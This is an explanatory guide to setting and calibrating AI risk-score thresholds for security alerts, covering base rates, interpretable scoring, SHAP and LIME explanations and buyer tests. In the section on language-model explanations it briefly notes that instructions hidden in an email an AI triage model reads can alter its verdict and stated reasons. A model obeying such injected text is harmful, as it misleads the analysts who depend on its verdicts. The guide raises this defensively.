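# Setting and adjusting AI risk thresholds with security analysts: feedback, explanation and trust

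## Alerts, risk scores and thresholds in security operations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and accounts, investigates signs of attack and responds to attacks. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are notices from security software that some activity matches a known attack or looks unusual. Many SOCs receive more alerts than their staff can read, so some use machine-learning tools that give each alert a risk score, a number that expresses how likely or how serious an attack is. They then set a threshold on the score. Alerts above the threshold go to a person or trigger an action, such as cutting a laptop off from the network, while the rest stay in a log and may well never be read.

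Choosing a threshold is partly a statistical problem, because real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. The choice also concerns the analysts who review the alerts, because it determines which alerts they see and how often those alerts are correct.

### From sensor to recorded outcome

An employee in an accounts department might open an emailed invoice that starts a hidden command-line program, which then contacts an unfamiliar server. A sensor on the laptop, part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, records each step as an event. A detection rule compares these events with a suspicious pattern, such as an office document starting a command-line program, and raises an alert when they match. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey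 of the research literature, cites practitioner reports of large companies that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

The alert goes to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers alerts and logs from across the organisation. There a scoring tool combines what the organisation knows about the alert: which rule matched, whose laptop it was, whether any other machine has contacted that server, and what else happened on the account that morning. The tool gives the alert a score, say 0.34. If the threshold is 0.10, the score exceeds it and the alert joins the queue. An analyst opens it, reads the email, looks up the server, perhaps rings the employee, and then either closes the alert as harmless or investigates further. This first judgement is called triage. Whoever closes the alert records the outcome, called a disposition.

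Alert dispositions don't all fit into "attack" or "no attack". A rule that flags outdated software is working correctly when it finds some, but the organisation may be keeping the old version on purpose because another system depends on it. Analysts often call this a benign trigger, to distinguish it from an alert with no security event behind it. A closing form with a single box for "false positive" records both cases the same way.

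Ndichu and colleagues call everything before the alert exists "upstream" and everything after it "downstream". A SOC can cut alert volume at either stage. An engineer can make the detection rule more selective, so that fewer alerts arise, or leave the rule alone and filter its alerts downstream with a risk-score threshold. A filtered alert still exists, so someone can check it later, whereas a narrower rule leaves only the raw events.

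Some cases reach the SOC without passing any threshold. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys SOCs every year. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports what triggers a response. Respondents most often named endpoint alerts (86%) and automated SIEM alerts (78%), but 77% named reports from users and 63% named evidence from threat hunting, in which analysts search for attackers who have raised no alert. These last two routes matter to anyone who sets a threshold, because they are among the few ways to learn about an attack that scored too low.

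### Analyst tiers, and who may change a threshold

SOCs commonly divide analysts into three tiers. In the scheme that Ndichu and colleagues describe, Tier 1 triages alerts, Tier 2 investigates incidents and handles escalations, and Tier 3 hunts for threats and does forensic work. Tier 1 analysts, who see the risk score first, are generally the least experienced.

Security operations centers (SOCs) do not have many analysts. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs was ten full-time staff, and 79% of the SOCs surveyed ran around the clock. Ten people working forty-hour weeks supply about 57 hours of work a day, which puts two to three people on duty at any moment in a round-the-clock SOC, and some of them are doing work other than triage.

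Organisations differ on who may change the threshold, but Tier 1 analysts usually may not. It is set in the SIEM or the scoring tool, which engineers maintain. The SOC manager or someone more senior should have to approve changes, because raising the threshold means accepting that the organisation will miss more attacks. In Crowley's 2025 counts, 183 of 443 respondents outsourced triage wholly or partly, while 126 of 433 did so for the configuration of security tools, so in at least some organisations the people who triage alerts and the people who control the alert settings have different employers.

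Thresholds can also change in effect without anyone's approval. If a vendor's update rescales the scores, different alerts will cross a threshold of 0.10 even though the setting hasn't changed. Ndichu and colleagues list ways that analysts cope with a long run of worthless alerts, such as blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and over-reliance on the tool's severity scores. An analyst who opens only the alerts marked "high" has in effect raised the threshold without a record in any change log.

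### The error measures and the base-rate problem

A false positive is a harmless event that a detector flags as malicious, and a false negative, or miss, is a malicious event that it treats as harmless. Recall is the share of malicious events that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of alerts are false.

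Take an organisation with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, the share of events that are malicious, is 1 in 10,000. Its detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds excellent. It flags 99 of the 100 malicious events. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The SOC therefore receives 10,098 alerts, and 99 of them, just under 1%, are real. The general form is Bayes' theorem:

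precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The detector classifies 99% of events correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000; earlier conference version, 1999) applied this reasoning to security. Axelsson began with the same numbers in a medical setting. If a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the disease's rarity when estimating that chance. He then imagined a small computer installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion,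 its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms were real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only from 66% to 58%. Precision therefore depends mainly on the false-positive rate, and improving recall has little effect on it.

Axelsson assumed his base rate because real figures were hard to find, and he invited readers to substitute their own. Later evidence suggests that his assumption was not too pessimistic. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, used alerts from one real SOC, and Ndichu and colleagues summarise the result as about 0.01% of daily alerts linked to true attacks. This is a share of the alerts that detection had already raised, and it is a hundred times lower than the 1% in the example above. The figure comes from a single organisation, though, and must depend heavily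 on which rules a SOC runs and what it counts as a true attack.

A threshold gives the SOC some control over this. If the detector produces a score, raising the cut-off lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. The first row below repeats the earlier example, and the other two use invented rates to show the direction of the trade-off.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Real attacks among them | Precision | Attacks missed |
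|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 99 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1,080 | 80 | 7.4% | 20 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 160 | 60 | 37.5% | 40 |

The best row depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a wasted investigation, and on how many alerts the team can handle.

### How many alerts, and how many go unread

Many figures on alert volume have been published, but they are not very reliable. Fuchs (2026) states in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a vendor-sponsored SANS paper, that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. SANS Institute's summary of the paper attributes the last two figures to the SANS 2025 SOC Survey. Neither appears in Crowley's published report on that survey, so their origin is unclear. His 2026 report does not count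 alerts either.

Vendor surveys suggest that security teams leave many alerts uninvestigated. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, from Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOC work, reports an average of 960 alerts a day across nearly 300 respondents and 3,181 in firms with 20,000 or more employees. About 40% of alerts were not investigated. In the company's 2026 survey of 250 security professionals, that share was 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). The drop may not reflect progress, since the two surveys may well have had different respondents. By contrast, a Ponemon Institute study commissioned by another vendor, Crogl, found that more than half of daily alerts go uninvestigated, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026).

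All of these numbers are self-reported, and most come from or through companies that sell products to address the problem. They also don't distinguish alerts that the SOC deliberately left below a threshold from alerts that sat in the queue because nobody got to them. A SOC that logs dispositions can get a better measure from its own records by computing the uninvestigated rate, which Ndichu and colleagues define as the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision.

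In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detection, up from 64% the year before. When asked how often they encounter them, 20% chose the top band, "more than 80%". The question does not specify whether this is a percentage of alerts or of something else, so the result cannot be used to estimate precision.

Even if these figures are considerably wrong, there would still be more alerts than staff could review. According to the SANS Institute summary, 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts without breaks. At the same rate, a ten-person SOC that did nothing but triage could read about 340 alerts a day.

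### Three things called calibration

Security staff and researchers use the word "calibration" for three different things, and discussions of thresholds go wrong when they run together.

A risk score is calibrated when it matches how often alerts with that score prove malicious. If a tool gives 1,000 alerts a score of 0.10 and about 100 of them prove malicious, the score is well calibrated at that point. Many products show a number from 0 to 100 that does not represent a probability. Such a score may still rank alerts in a sensible order, but the display makes it easy for an analyst to misread 73 as "73% likely".

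Engineers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold when they mean moving it, but "adjusting" is the better word, because moving a threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 changes who sees which alerts without changing the scores. A threshold can be badly chosen even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, and a threshold found by trial and error can work tolerably on scores that aren't meaningful as probabilities. A threshold of the second kind is fragile, because alerts, systems and attackers change over time (engineers call this drift) and nobody can tell from the scores alone that it has stopped working.

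Trust is what an analyst believes about a tool, and it is well calibrated when that belief matches the tool's reliability. Reliance is what the analyst does with the tool's output. Trust and reliance often go together, but an analyst with 200 alerts still to read may think poorly of a tool and close everything it marks as harmless anyway, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may check every verdict because the procedure requires it. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict without looking for evidence against it.

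Crowley writes in the 2026 report that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is "an analyst who trusts" a bad tool, rather than the tool itself. Strictly, this is a risk of reliance, because trust does no harm until an analyst acts on it, for example by closing an alert. His figures suggest that many SOCs have no agreed way of handling this risk. Of the 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, so where no workflow is defined, each analyst largely decides when to follow an output and when to check it.

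### Why a threshold is partly a decision about people

Axelsson saw that volume and precision affect analysts separately. In his hypothetical installation, one security officer could investigate every alarm, but Axelsson expected the officer would soon learn to ignore them all if too few were true. Based on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, he thought most people would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to attack an alarm system during normal operating hours, when staff are used to false alarms and more likely to dismiss a real one.

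He acknowledged that he was borrowing from other industries because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. Twenty years later, *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced a platform for running them, but still found few quantitative experiments on security analysts. It cited research showing that operators perform worse when true events are rare and false alarms are frequent. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the same is true of analysts in a SOC, but experiments with analysts and AI verdicts are needed to measure how much worse they perform.

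At the 1.0% precision in the table of invented settings, an analyst who opens forty alerts in a shift would meet a real attack about once every two and a half shifts. Closing every alert at a glance would be right 99 times in 100, so the analyst would get very little feedback that it was a bad habit. At 37.5% precision, forty alerts would contain fifteen real attacks, and the analyst would have good reason to take each flag seriously, perhaps too seriously when a flag is wrong. At this setting, forty attacks a day would also fall below the threshold, where no analyst sees them and no disposition records that the tool was wrong.

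## Choosing a scoring model that analysts can check

An analyst who opens an alert with a score of 0.475 needs to judge whether the score is wrong, but cannot do so from the number alone. Many tools therefore include an explanation of how the score arose. The explanation's usefulness depends on how the tool produces it.

A person can read the calculation in an interpretable-by-design model, such as a short rule list or a sum of points. A black box model is too complicated to read or kept secret by its vendor, so any explanation of its output is post-hoc, meaning a second method produces it afterwards. A language model takes the alert as input and produces a verdict with reasons in prose. The table compares what an analyst can verify in each case and what they can do when a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

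| Tool | Source of the account | What an analyst can verify | How to correct for mistaken evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The rule that matched | Whether each condition holds | Strike out the condition and read on down the list |
| Points system | The points that make up the total | Each signal, and the addition | Subtract the points |
| Explainable boosting machine | One curve per feature | Each value and what it contributed | Read the contribution of the right value off the curve |
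| Black box with LIME, SHAP or LEMNA | A simpler model fitted to the black box's answers | Whether the named facts are true, but not how the model combined them | Change the input and run the model again |
| Language model | Text that the model writes alongside its verdict | Whether the named facts are true | Change the input and ask again, several times |

### Rule lists, points and curves

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first match decides the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules that predicts, from age, sex and number of past offences, whether someone will be arrested within two years. On data from one Florida county it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising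 this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A SOC could not use the formula unchanged. If 1 event in 10,000 is malicious, an empty list that treats everything as harmless has an error of only 0.01%, so no rule could reduce the error enough to stay. The SOC would have to weight a miss far more heavily than a false alarm.

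A points system gives each signal a fixed number of points and adds them up. Rudin describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 and keeps the number of signals small. It also produces a table that converts totals to risks. In her example, a total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a total of 1 means 50.0% and a total of 2 means 73.1%. The risk rises equally between these three totals but not across the whole scale, because the points add up in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen.

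Suppose a SOC scores sign-ins to company accounts this way, with points that need not be whole numbers. About 1% of the sign-ins that reach the model are malicious, so the odds are 1 to 99 and the baseline is −4.6. A sign-in from a new country adds 1.5, a new device adds 1.0, and impossible travel (two sign-ins too far apart for anyone to have made the journey) adds 2.0. A sign-in with all three signals gets

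−4.6 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 2.0 = −0.1

and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.1) = 0.475.

The analyst recognises the "new country" as the location of the company's own virtual private network (VPN), which routes staff connections through a server abroad. Without the 1.5 points for that signal, the total is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. If the threshold is 0.10, the alert stays in the queue. A careful analyst would then notice that the impossible travel signal may rest on the same false location. If it does, removing its 2.0 points lowers the total to −3.6 and the probability to 0.03, which is below the threshold. The model does not flag the connection between the two signals, but the printed sum makes it easy to see.

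The subtraction gives the exact score that this model would have calculated for a sign-in without the signal. A model trained without the country signal would have assigned different points to the other signals, so the subtraction does not give that model's score. It also assumes that the employee was in the usual country, which is a stronger assumption than treating the location as unknown.

Fixed points suit signals that are either present or absent. For quantities, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) replaces each fixed number with a curve, so that three failed sign-ins might add 0.1 and forty might add 1.8. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes an EBM's prediction as a simple sum of feature contributions and claims accuracy comparable to random forests and XGBoost, two common black-box models that combine many decision trees. This claim is about EBMs in general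 and is not a security result. Some EBMs also include terms for pairs of features, so an analyst who corrects one value must also correct the pair terms.

Risk-based alerting adds up points for a user or device over time in the same way. A detection rule that matches adds points to the total instead of raising its own alert, and the system raises one alert when the total over, say, a day crosses a threshold. The analyst sees the events behind the total and can subtract the points for any that have an innocent cause. Engineers often choose the points by judgement, so the total may not be a calibrated score.

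This method can overcount repeated events. Three new-country events in one afternoon, all from the same VPN server, would add 4.5 points on the scale above, as much as the three different signals did. Counting each rule once a day prevents this, but it also ignores meaningful repetition. Analysts also can't check a total if the points behind it are hidden, however simple the sum is, so buyers should ask for the points themselves. Rudin counts a secret model as a black box even if it is simple, and she thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Ndichu and colleagues note that vendors of risk-based alerting keep the logic for feeding results back into the detectors proprietary.

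### How LIME, SHAP and LEMNA build an explanation

When nobody can read a model, the usual way to explain its scores is to vary its inputs and see how the outputs change. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes three methods that need only the model's outputs. One of them, LIME, makes several hundred altered copies of an alert by switching off features at random, then has the model score each copy. It fits a linear model to these scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original alert. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, usually shown as a bar chart with one bar per feature.

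SHAP follows the same steps but weights the copies so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payout fairly among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The bars add up to the difference between the alert's score and a reference score. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models for cases where a single linear model would fit poorly.

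*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the methods with a log line that records a failed password for the invalid user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. In the paper's example, LIME would pick out phrases such as "Failed password" and "invalid user", SHAP would attach numbers to "invalid user", "admin" and the address, and LEMNA would highlight the unusual username and the failures from that address. An analyst can confirm all of this by reading the log line. The analyst most needs to notice that the attempt came from inside, since addresses beginning with 192.168 belong to private networks, and none of the three explanations would show this.

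Striking out a bar in a SHAP chart corrects the score only if the black-box model adds its signals up, but analysts will be tempted to do it because the chart looks much like the points sum, which they can correct that way. For example, models A and B both use two signals, a new country and a new device, and both have a baseline of −4.6. Model A adds 4.0 only when both signals are present, while Model B adds 4.0 when at least one is. For a sign-in with both signals, each signal's Shapley value (measured against a sign-in with neither) is 2.0 in both models, so the analyst sees the same chart.

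| | Model A (needs both signals) | Model B (needs only one) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the alert | −0.6, or 0.35 | −0.6, or 0.35 |
| Bars for country and device | +2.0 and +2.0 | +2.0 and +2.0 |
| After deleting the country bar | −2.6, or 0.07 | −2.6, or 0.07 |
| After running the model again without the country signal | −4.6, or 0.01 | −0.6, or 0.35 |

In Model A, deleting the bar leaves the score too high. In Model B, it takes the score below a threshold of 0.10, although the model would still have scored the alert 0.35 because of the new device. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from the chart, because a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of features and the analyst is asking about one. Many SHAP tools also use an average of past alerts as the reference, so deleting a bar treats the feature as typical rather than absent. The reliable way to get the model's score without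 a feature is to change the input and run the model again. A buyer should ask whether the product lets analysts do that from the alert.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin would avoid the problem by using a readable model instead of a black box for high-stakes decisions whenever the readable model performs as well, which she thinks is usually the case. She writes that complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. In her example, a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

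Her theoretical reason is that limited data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple, readable model, though that isn't guaranteed. She acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

She also objects to post-hoc explanations in principle. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Worse, it can match the model's predictions while using different evidence. For example, a score built on age and criminal record may correlate with race, and an explanation based on race could then predict the score well without describing how it was calculated. Her point about information from outside the database matters most to a SOC. An analyst who knows about the VPN can't tell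 how far to lower a black-box score without knowing how much the country raised it.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI/ML for Network Security* that replacing black boxes with readable models is "in general impractical" in their field. Network traffic arrives as packets, long sequences of bytes whose meaning depends on their position and on the protocol. The researchers argue that finding the patterns that matter is increasingly done with black boxes. They prefer to train the black box first and then use a tool called Trustee to extract a readable decision tree from it for inspection.

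The two positions concern different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. An alert that has reached the SIEM consists of named facts, such as which rule matched, whose laptop it was and whether the server is new. Rudin expects no loss of accuracy from a readable model on data like this. A detector that reads raw packets or program code is closer to what Jacobs and colleagues have in mind. A SOC can combine the two approaches by feeding a black-box detector's output into a readable score as one signal, though the analyst can't see how the detector produced it.

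### What tests on security models found

Warnecke and colleagues tested post-hoc explanation methods on four neural networks, two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds flaws in program code. The work is from 2019 and the networks had only four to six layers, so the models are dated, but LIME and SHAP are still in use. They ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured how much the lists of most important features overlapped, where 1 means identical lists. The averages were 0.35 for LIME, 0.29 for LEMNA and 0.28 for SHAP. On one of the Android networks, which reads whole programs, none of the three exceeded 0.04. Methods that use the network's internal parameters, such as integrated gradients, scored 1.0 throughout because they involve no random sampling.

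They also removed the features each method had identified and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. On their summary measure, where lower is better, integrated gradients averaged 0.43, LIME 0.58 and SHAP 0.82. If they couldn't access a vendor model's internals, they would use LIME, or train a copy on the model's outputs and explain the copy.

Sampling methods did especially badly on harmless files. They depend on altered copies that change the verdict, and switching off features rarely turns a harmless app into a malicious one. On one Android dataset, only 31% of harmless apps produced enough such copies for a usable explanation. For some of the others, the explanation was a chart of zeros. This is awkward for a SOC, where most verdicts are "harmless" and an analyst may want to know why. Speed also varied between methods, and SHAP took 9.1 seconds per app on that dataset. At that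 rate, 10,000 alerts would take about 25 hours to process.

These results don't apply to every product that displays SHAP values. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, calculates the values from the trees without random sampling, so it is faster and gives the same chart each time. It doesn't solve the problem with deleting bars, though.

Jacobs and colleagues rebuilt published black-box network classifiers, used Trustee to extract decision trees from them, and found a problem with the classifiers themselves. One classifier separated VPN traffic from other traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9% in the original publication. A tree with three decision points reproduced all its verdicts using only three bytes near the start of each recording, and those bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. The other traffic contained a type of header that about 90% of the VPN recordings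 lacked, so the same byte position held a protocol number in one group and part of a machine's hardware address in the other.

The researchers then altered the three bytes so that, by the tree's logic, the classifier should have misjudged every VPN recording, but its accuracy didn't change. Its performance dropped to roughly that of a coin toss only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The classifier had many such shortcuts available, and the tree had captured one set of them. As Rudin warned, the tree could match every verdict without identifying what the classifier depended on, although it did lead the researchers to the fault.

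Two more of their cases used CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks. For each they report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. A random forest scored 1.0 on Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal the contents of its memory. The test data held as few as three examples, and the connection stayed open between requests in all of the simulated attacks. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection each time, and the forest detected none of them. The second model, nPrintML, scored 0.999 on the dataset, partly by using the time-to-live field, which limits how many network hops a packet may make. The attacks came from machines outside the network, so the field's value differed between attack traffic and harmless traffic. On traffic from a university campus, nPrintML's average F1 was 0.28, and it found no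 denial-of-service attacks. The campus labels came from another detection system and weren't perfect, but labelling errors can hardly explain such a large drop.

A readable model trained on the same data would probably have taken the same shortcuts. In the VPN case, a three-point decision tree matched the neural network's accuracy exactly, and both models were useless for detecting VPNs. But an engineer who reads the tree can see the fault in minutes. The high benchmark scores of black-box models are therefore weak evidence that a SOC would lose real detections by choosing a readable model.

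A model that relies on shortcuts can be repaired. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes researchers who used Trustee on models trained with their own campus data, found one shortcut and then another, and collected new data until no obvious ones remained. LIME and SHAP results agreed with the first finding, but the researchers didn't consider them enough to establish it.

Recent comparisons have not settled the accuracy question. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.97 for its preferred method, XGBoost with SHAP, against 0.95 for a random forest and 0.92 for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. It also used the CIC-IDS-2017 data and did not test a rule list or points system. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which covers attacks on internet-connected devices,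 the best two of three tree-based models had F1 scores of 0.9856 and 0.9854. Such near-ties fit Rudin's idea of a large group of equally good models, but all three models were ensembles of many trees, not simple models.

The test conditions in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* also differ greatly from those in a SOC. Its random forest had a recall of 96.9%, a false-positive rate of 0.23% and a precision of 99.9% on what the paper calls the natural test. These figures imply that about 64% of the test traffic was malicious. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4%. Research on shortcuts also continues, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for them in encrypted-traffic classifiers.

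A SOC can test how well a points system would work on its own alerts. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black-box model should have to report the accuracy of a readable alternative. A buyer can make this comparison a condition of a trial, with both models trained on the same past alerts and tested on later ones.

### Written reasons from a language model

A language model's written explanation is easier to read than a bar chart, but it doesn't record how the model reached its verdict. The model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that they include what determined the verdict. Reasons written after the verdict can't have influenced it, and although reasons written before it may have, so may any part of the alert, including parts the explanation leaves out.

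An explanation is faithful when it accurately represents what the model computed. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and that experts should focus on verifying outputs. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how often written reasons are unfaithful.

Security research offers more evidence on whether people like a language model's explanations than on whether those explanations are faithful. In one experiment that Ndichu and colleagues review, six experts rated the usefulness and readability of a model's log analysis at 4.19 to 4.50 out of 5. The same system's F1 was no higher than 0.45 on the separate task of finding anomalies in logs, so a system can write readable analysis without giving reliable verdicts. The four security benchmarks for language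 models that the survey examines do not directly measure triage accuracy on real alerts or how often a model invents facts, let alone whether its stated reasons moved the verdict, so the faithfulness of explanations in SOC work is largely unknown. Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts would accept lower accuracy in return for explanations that seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which makes an unfaithful explanation more dangerous.

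An analyst can still use the text as a list of leads. A claim such as "This server first appeared on the network this morning" can be checked against the logs, whether or not it influenced the verdict. Correcting the verdict is harder because there are no points to subtract. The analyst has to supply the missing fact and ask again, and a remark such as "that is our own VPN" may sway the model more than it should. Attackers can also influence the model through prompt injection. If the model reads an email as part of the alert, instructions hidden in that email may change both the verdict and the reasons.

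It is safer to have a points system set the score and a language model only put the sum into words. The analyst can then compare the text with the points. If the language model describes a SHAP chart instead, the chart can differ from the black box's calculation, and the text can differ from the chart.

### Tests a buyer can run

A few hundred of the SOC's own past alerts are enough to start. They should include every available confirmed attack and many harmless alerts, from both sides of the threshold.

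Fidelity is how closely the explanation agrees with the model. For a points system, someone recalculates the score from the printed points in a spreadsheet, and the result should match the model's score on every alert. For an extracted tree, fidelity is how often the tree and the black box give the same verdict. For LIME, it is how closely the small linear model predicts the black box's scores on new altered copies of an alert. The buyer should calculate agreement separately for alerts above the threshold. If only 1% of alerts score that high, an explanation that predicts "harmless" every time still agrees with the black box on the other 99%. A language model's reasons contain no predictions to compare, so their fidelity has to be checked with the removal test below.

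To measure stability, the buyer runs the explanation several times on the same alert and divides the number of top-ten features shared between runs by ten. Warnecke and colleagues, who define this overlap, expect it to be close to 1. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) adapts their criteria to network intrusion detection. If the overlap is 0.4, an auditor who regenerates the explanation next month may see mostly different evidence from what the analyst saw. With a language model, the buyer repeats the request ten times, changing the order of the fields in some of the repeats, and records each verdict and the facts the model cites.

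Removing the evidence that an explanation names is the test closest to the question an analyst would ask. The buyer replaces the three features that the explanation ranks highest with ordinary values and has the model score the alert again. For comparison, the buyer does the same with three randomly chosen features. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.15 without the named evidence but only to 0.78 without the random features, the explanation has identified features that strongly affect the score. The replacement values should be realistic, because a blank field may create an alert unlike any the model was trained on.

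If the score hardly moves, either the explanation is wrong or other features carry the same information, as in the VPN classifier. Removing related features together, such as everything derived from the sign-in location, helps show which is the case. For a language model, the buyer deletes the cited log line from the input and compares the verdicts over repeated requests. If the verdict is "malicious" nine times in ten with the line and eight times in ten without it, the line probably did not determine the verdict.

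The buyer should also test the model by keeping the attack and changing an incidental detail, as Jacobs and colleagues did when they closed the Heartbleed connections. If the score drops sharply, it depended on that detail, even if the explanation named something else.

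## Setting the first thresholds

A team that has chosen a scoring model can set its first threshold in six steps. It checks whether the scores are calibrated, recalibrates them if needed, states what investigations and missed attacks cost, states how many alerts its analysts can investigate, chooses a threshold, and tests it on alerts that arrived after the training data. Calibration comes first because the cost rule treats each score as a probability.

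In this example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are malicious. This 1% base rate is about a hundred times the share that Yang, Chen and colleagues found in one real SOC, but it keeps the numbers readable. The team knows how many attacks are among the low-scoring alerts because it has investigated a random sample of them, which is part of collecting analyst feedback.

### Checking the scores

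A reliability table sorts past alerts into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of alerts that proved malicious. The tool's raw scores might look like this:

| Raw score | Average raw score | Alerts a day | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90 | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 120 | 12 | 10% |
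| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Below 0.2 | 0.05 | 9,400 | 2 | 0.02% |

The tool ranks alerts well, since the share of attacks rises with the score, but every score is too high. If the scores were probabilities, their sum would be roughly the number of attacks, but it is 762 and there were 100 attacks. A threshold of 0.01 on this scale would send analysts all the alerts in the top four rows and probably most of the fifth.

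One day's alerts are too few for this check. If 12 of 120 alerts are attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, so the team should pool several weeks of alerts.

The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and a harmless alert as 0, so lower is better. If each alert had its band's average score, the raw scores would have a Brier score of 0.0144. A useless tool that scored every alert 0.01 would do better, at 0.0099. Replacing each raw score with the share of attacks in its band lowers the Brier score to 0.0054. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell the two classes apart. A worse-calibrated model can therefore have a lower score,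 so the team should read the score alongside the table.

### Repairing the scores

The usual repair leaves the model alone and adds a second, much smaller model that converts raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A × score + B))

Only A and B have to be estimated from the data, so a small sample is enough, but the curve can only correct distortions of roughly that shape. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It merges neighbouring groups of alerts whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower attack rate. For example, if the lower-scoring group has a rate of 9% and an equally large, higher-scoring group has a rate of 7%, they become one group at 8%. The five shares in the table already rise with the score, so isotonic regression applied to those five groups would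 leave them unchanged.

scikit-learn advises using isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 samples, and fitting either method on data that the model did not train on. It also notes that Platt scaling can struggle when one class is very rare, which describes every SOC. Isotonic regression has an awkward habit of its own here. If the lowest group in the sample happens to contain no attacks, those alerts get a probability of exactly zero, and no cost rule will ever send one to an analyst.

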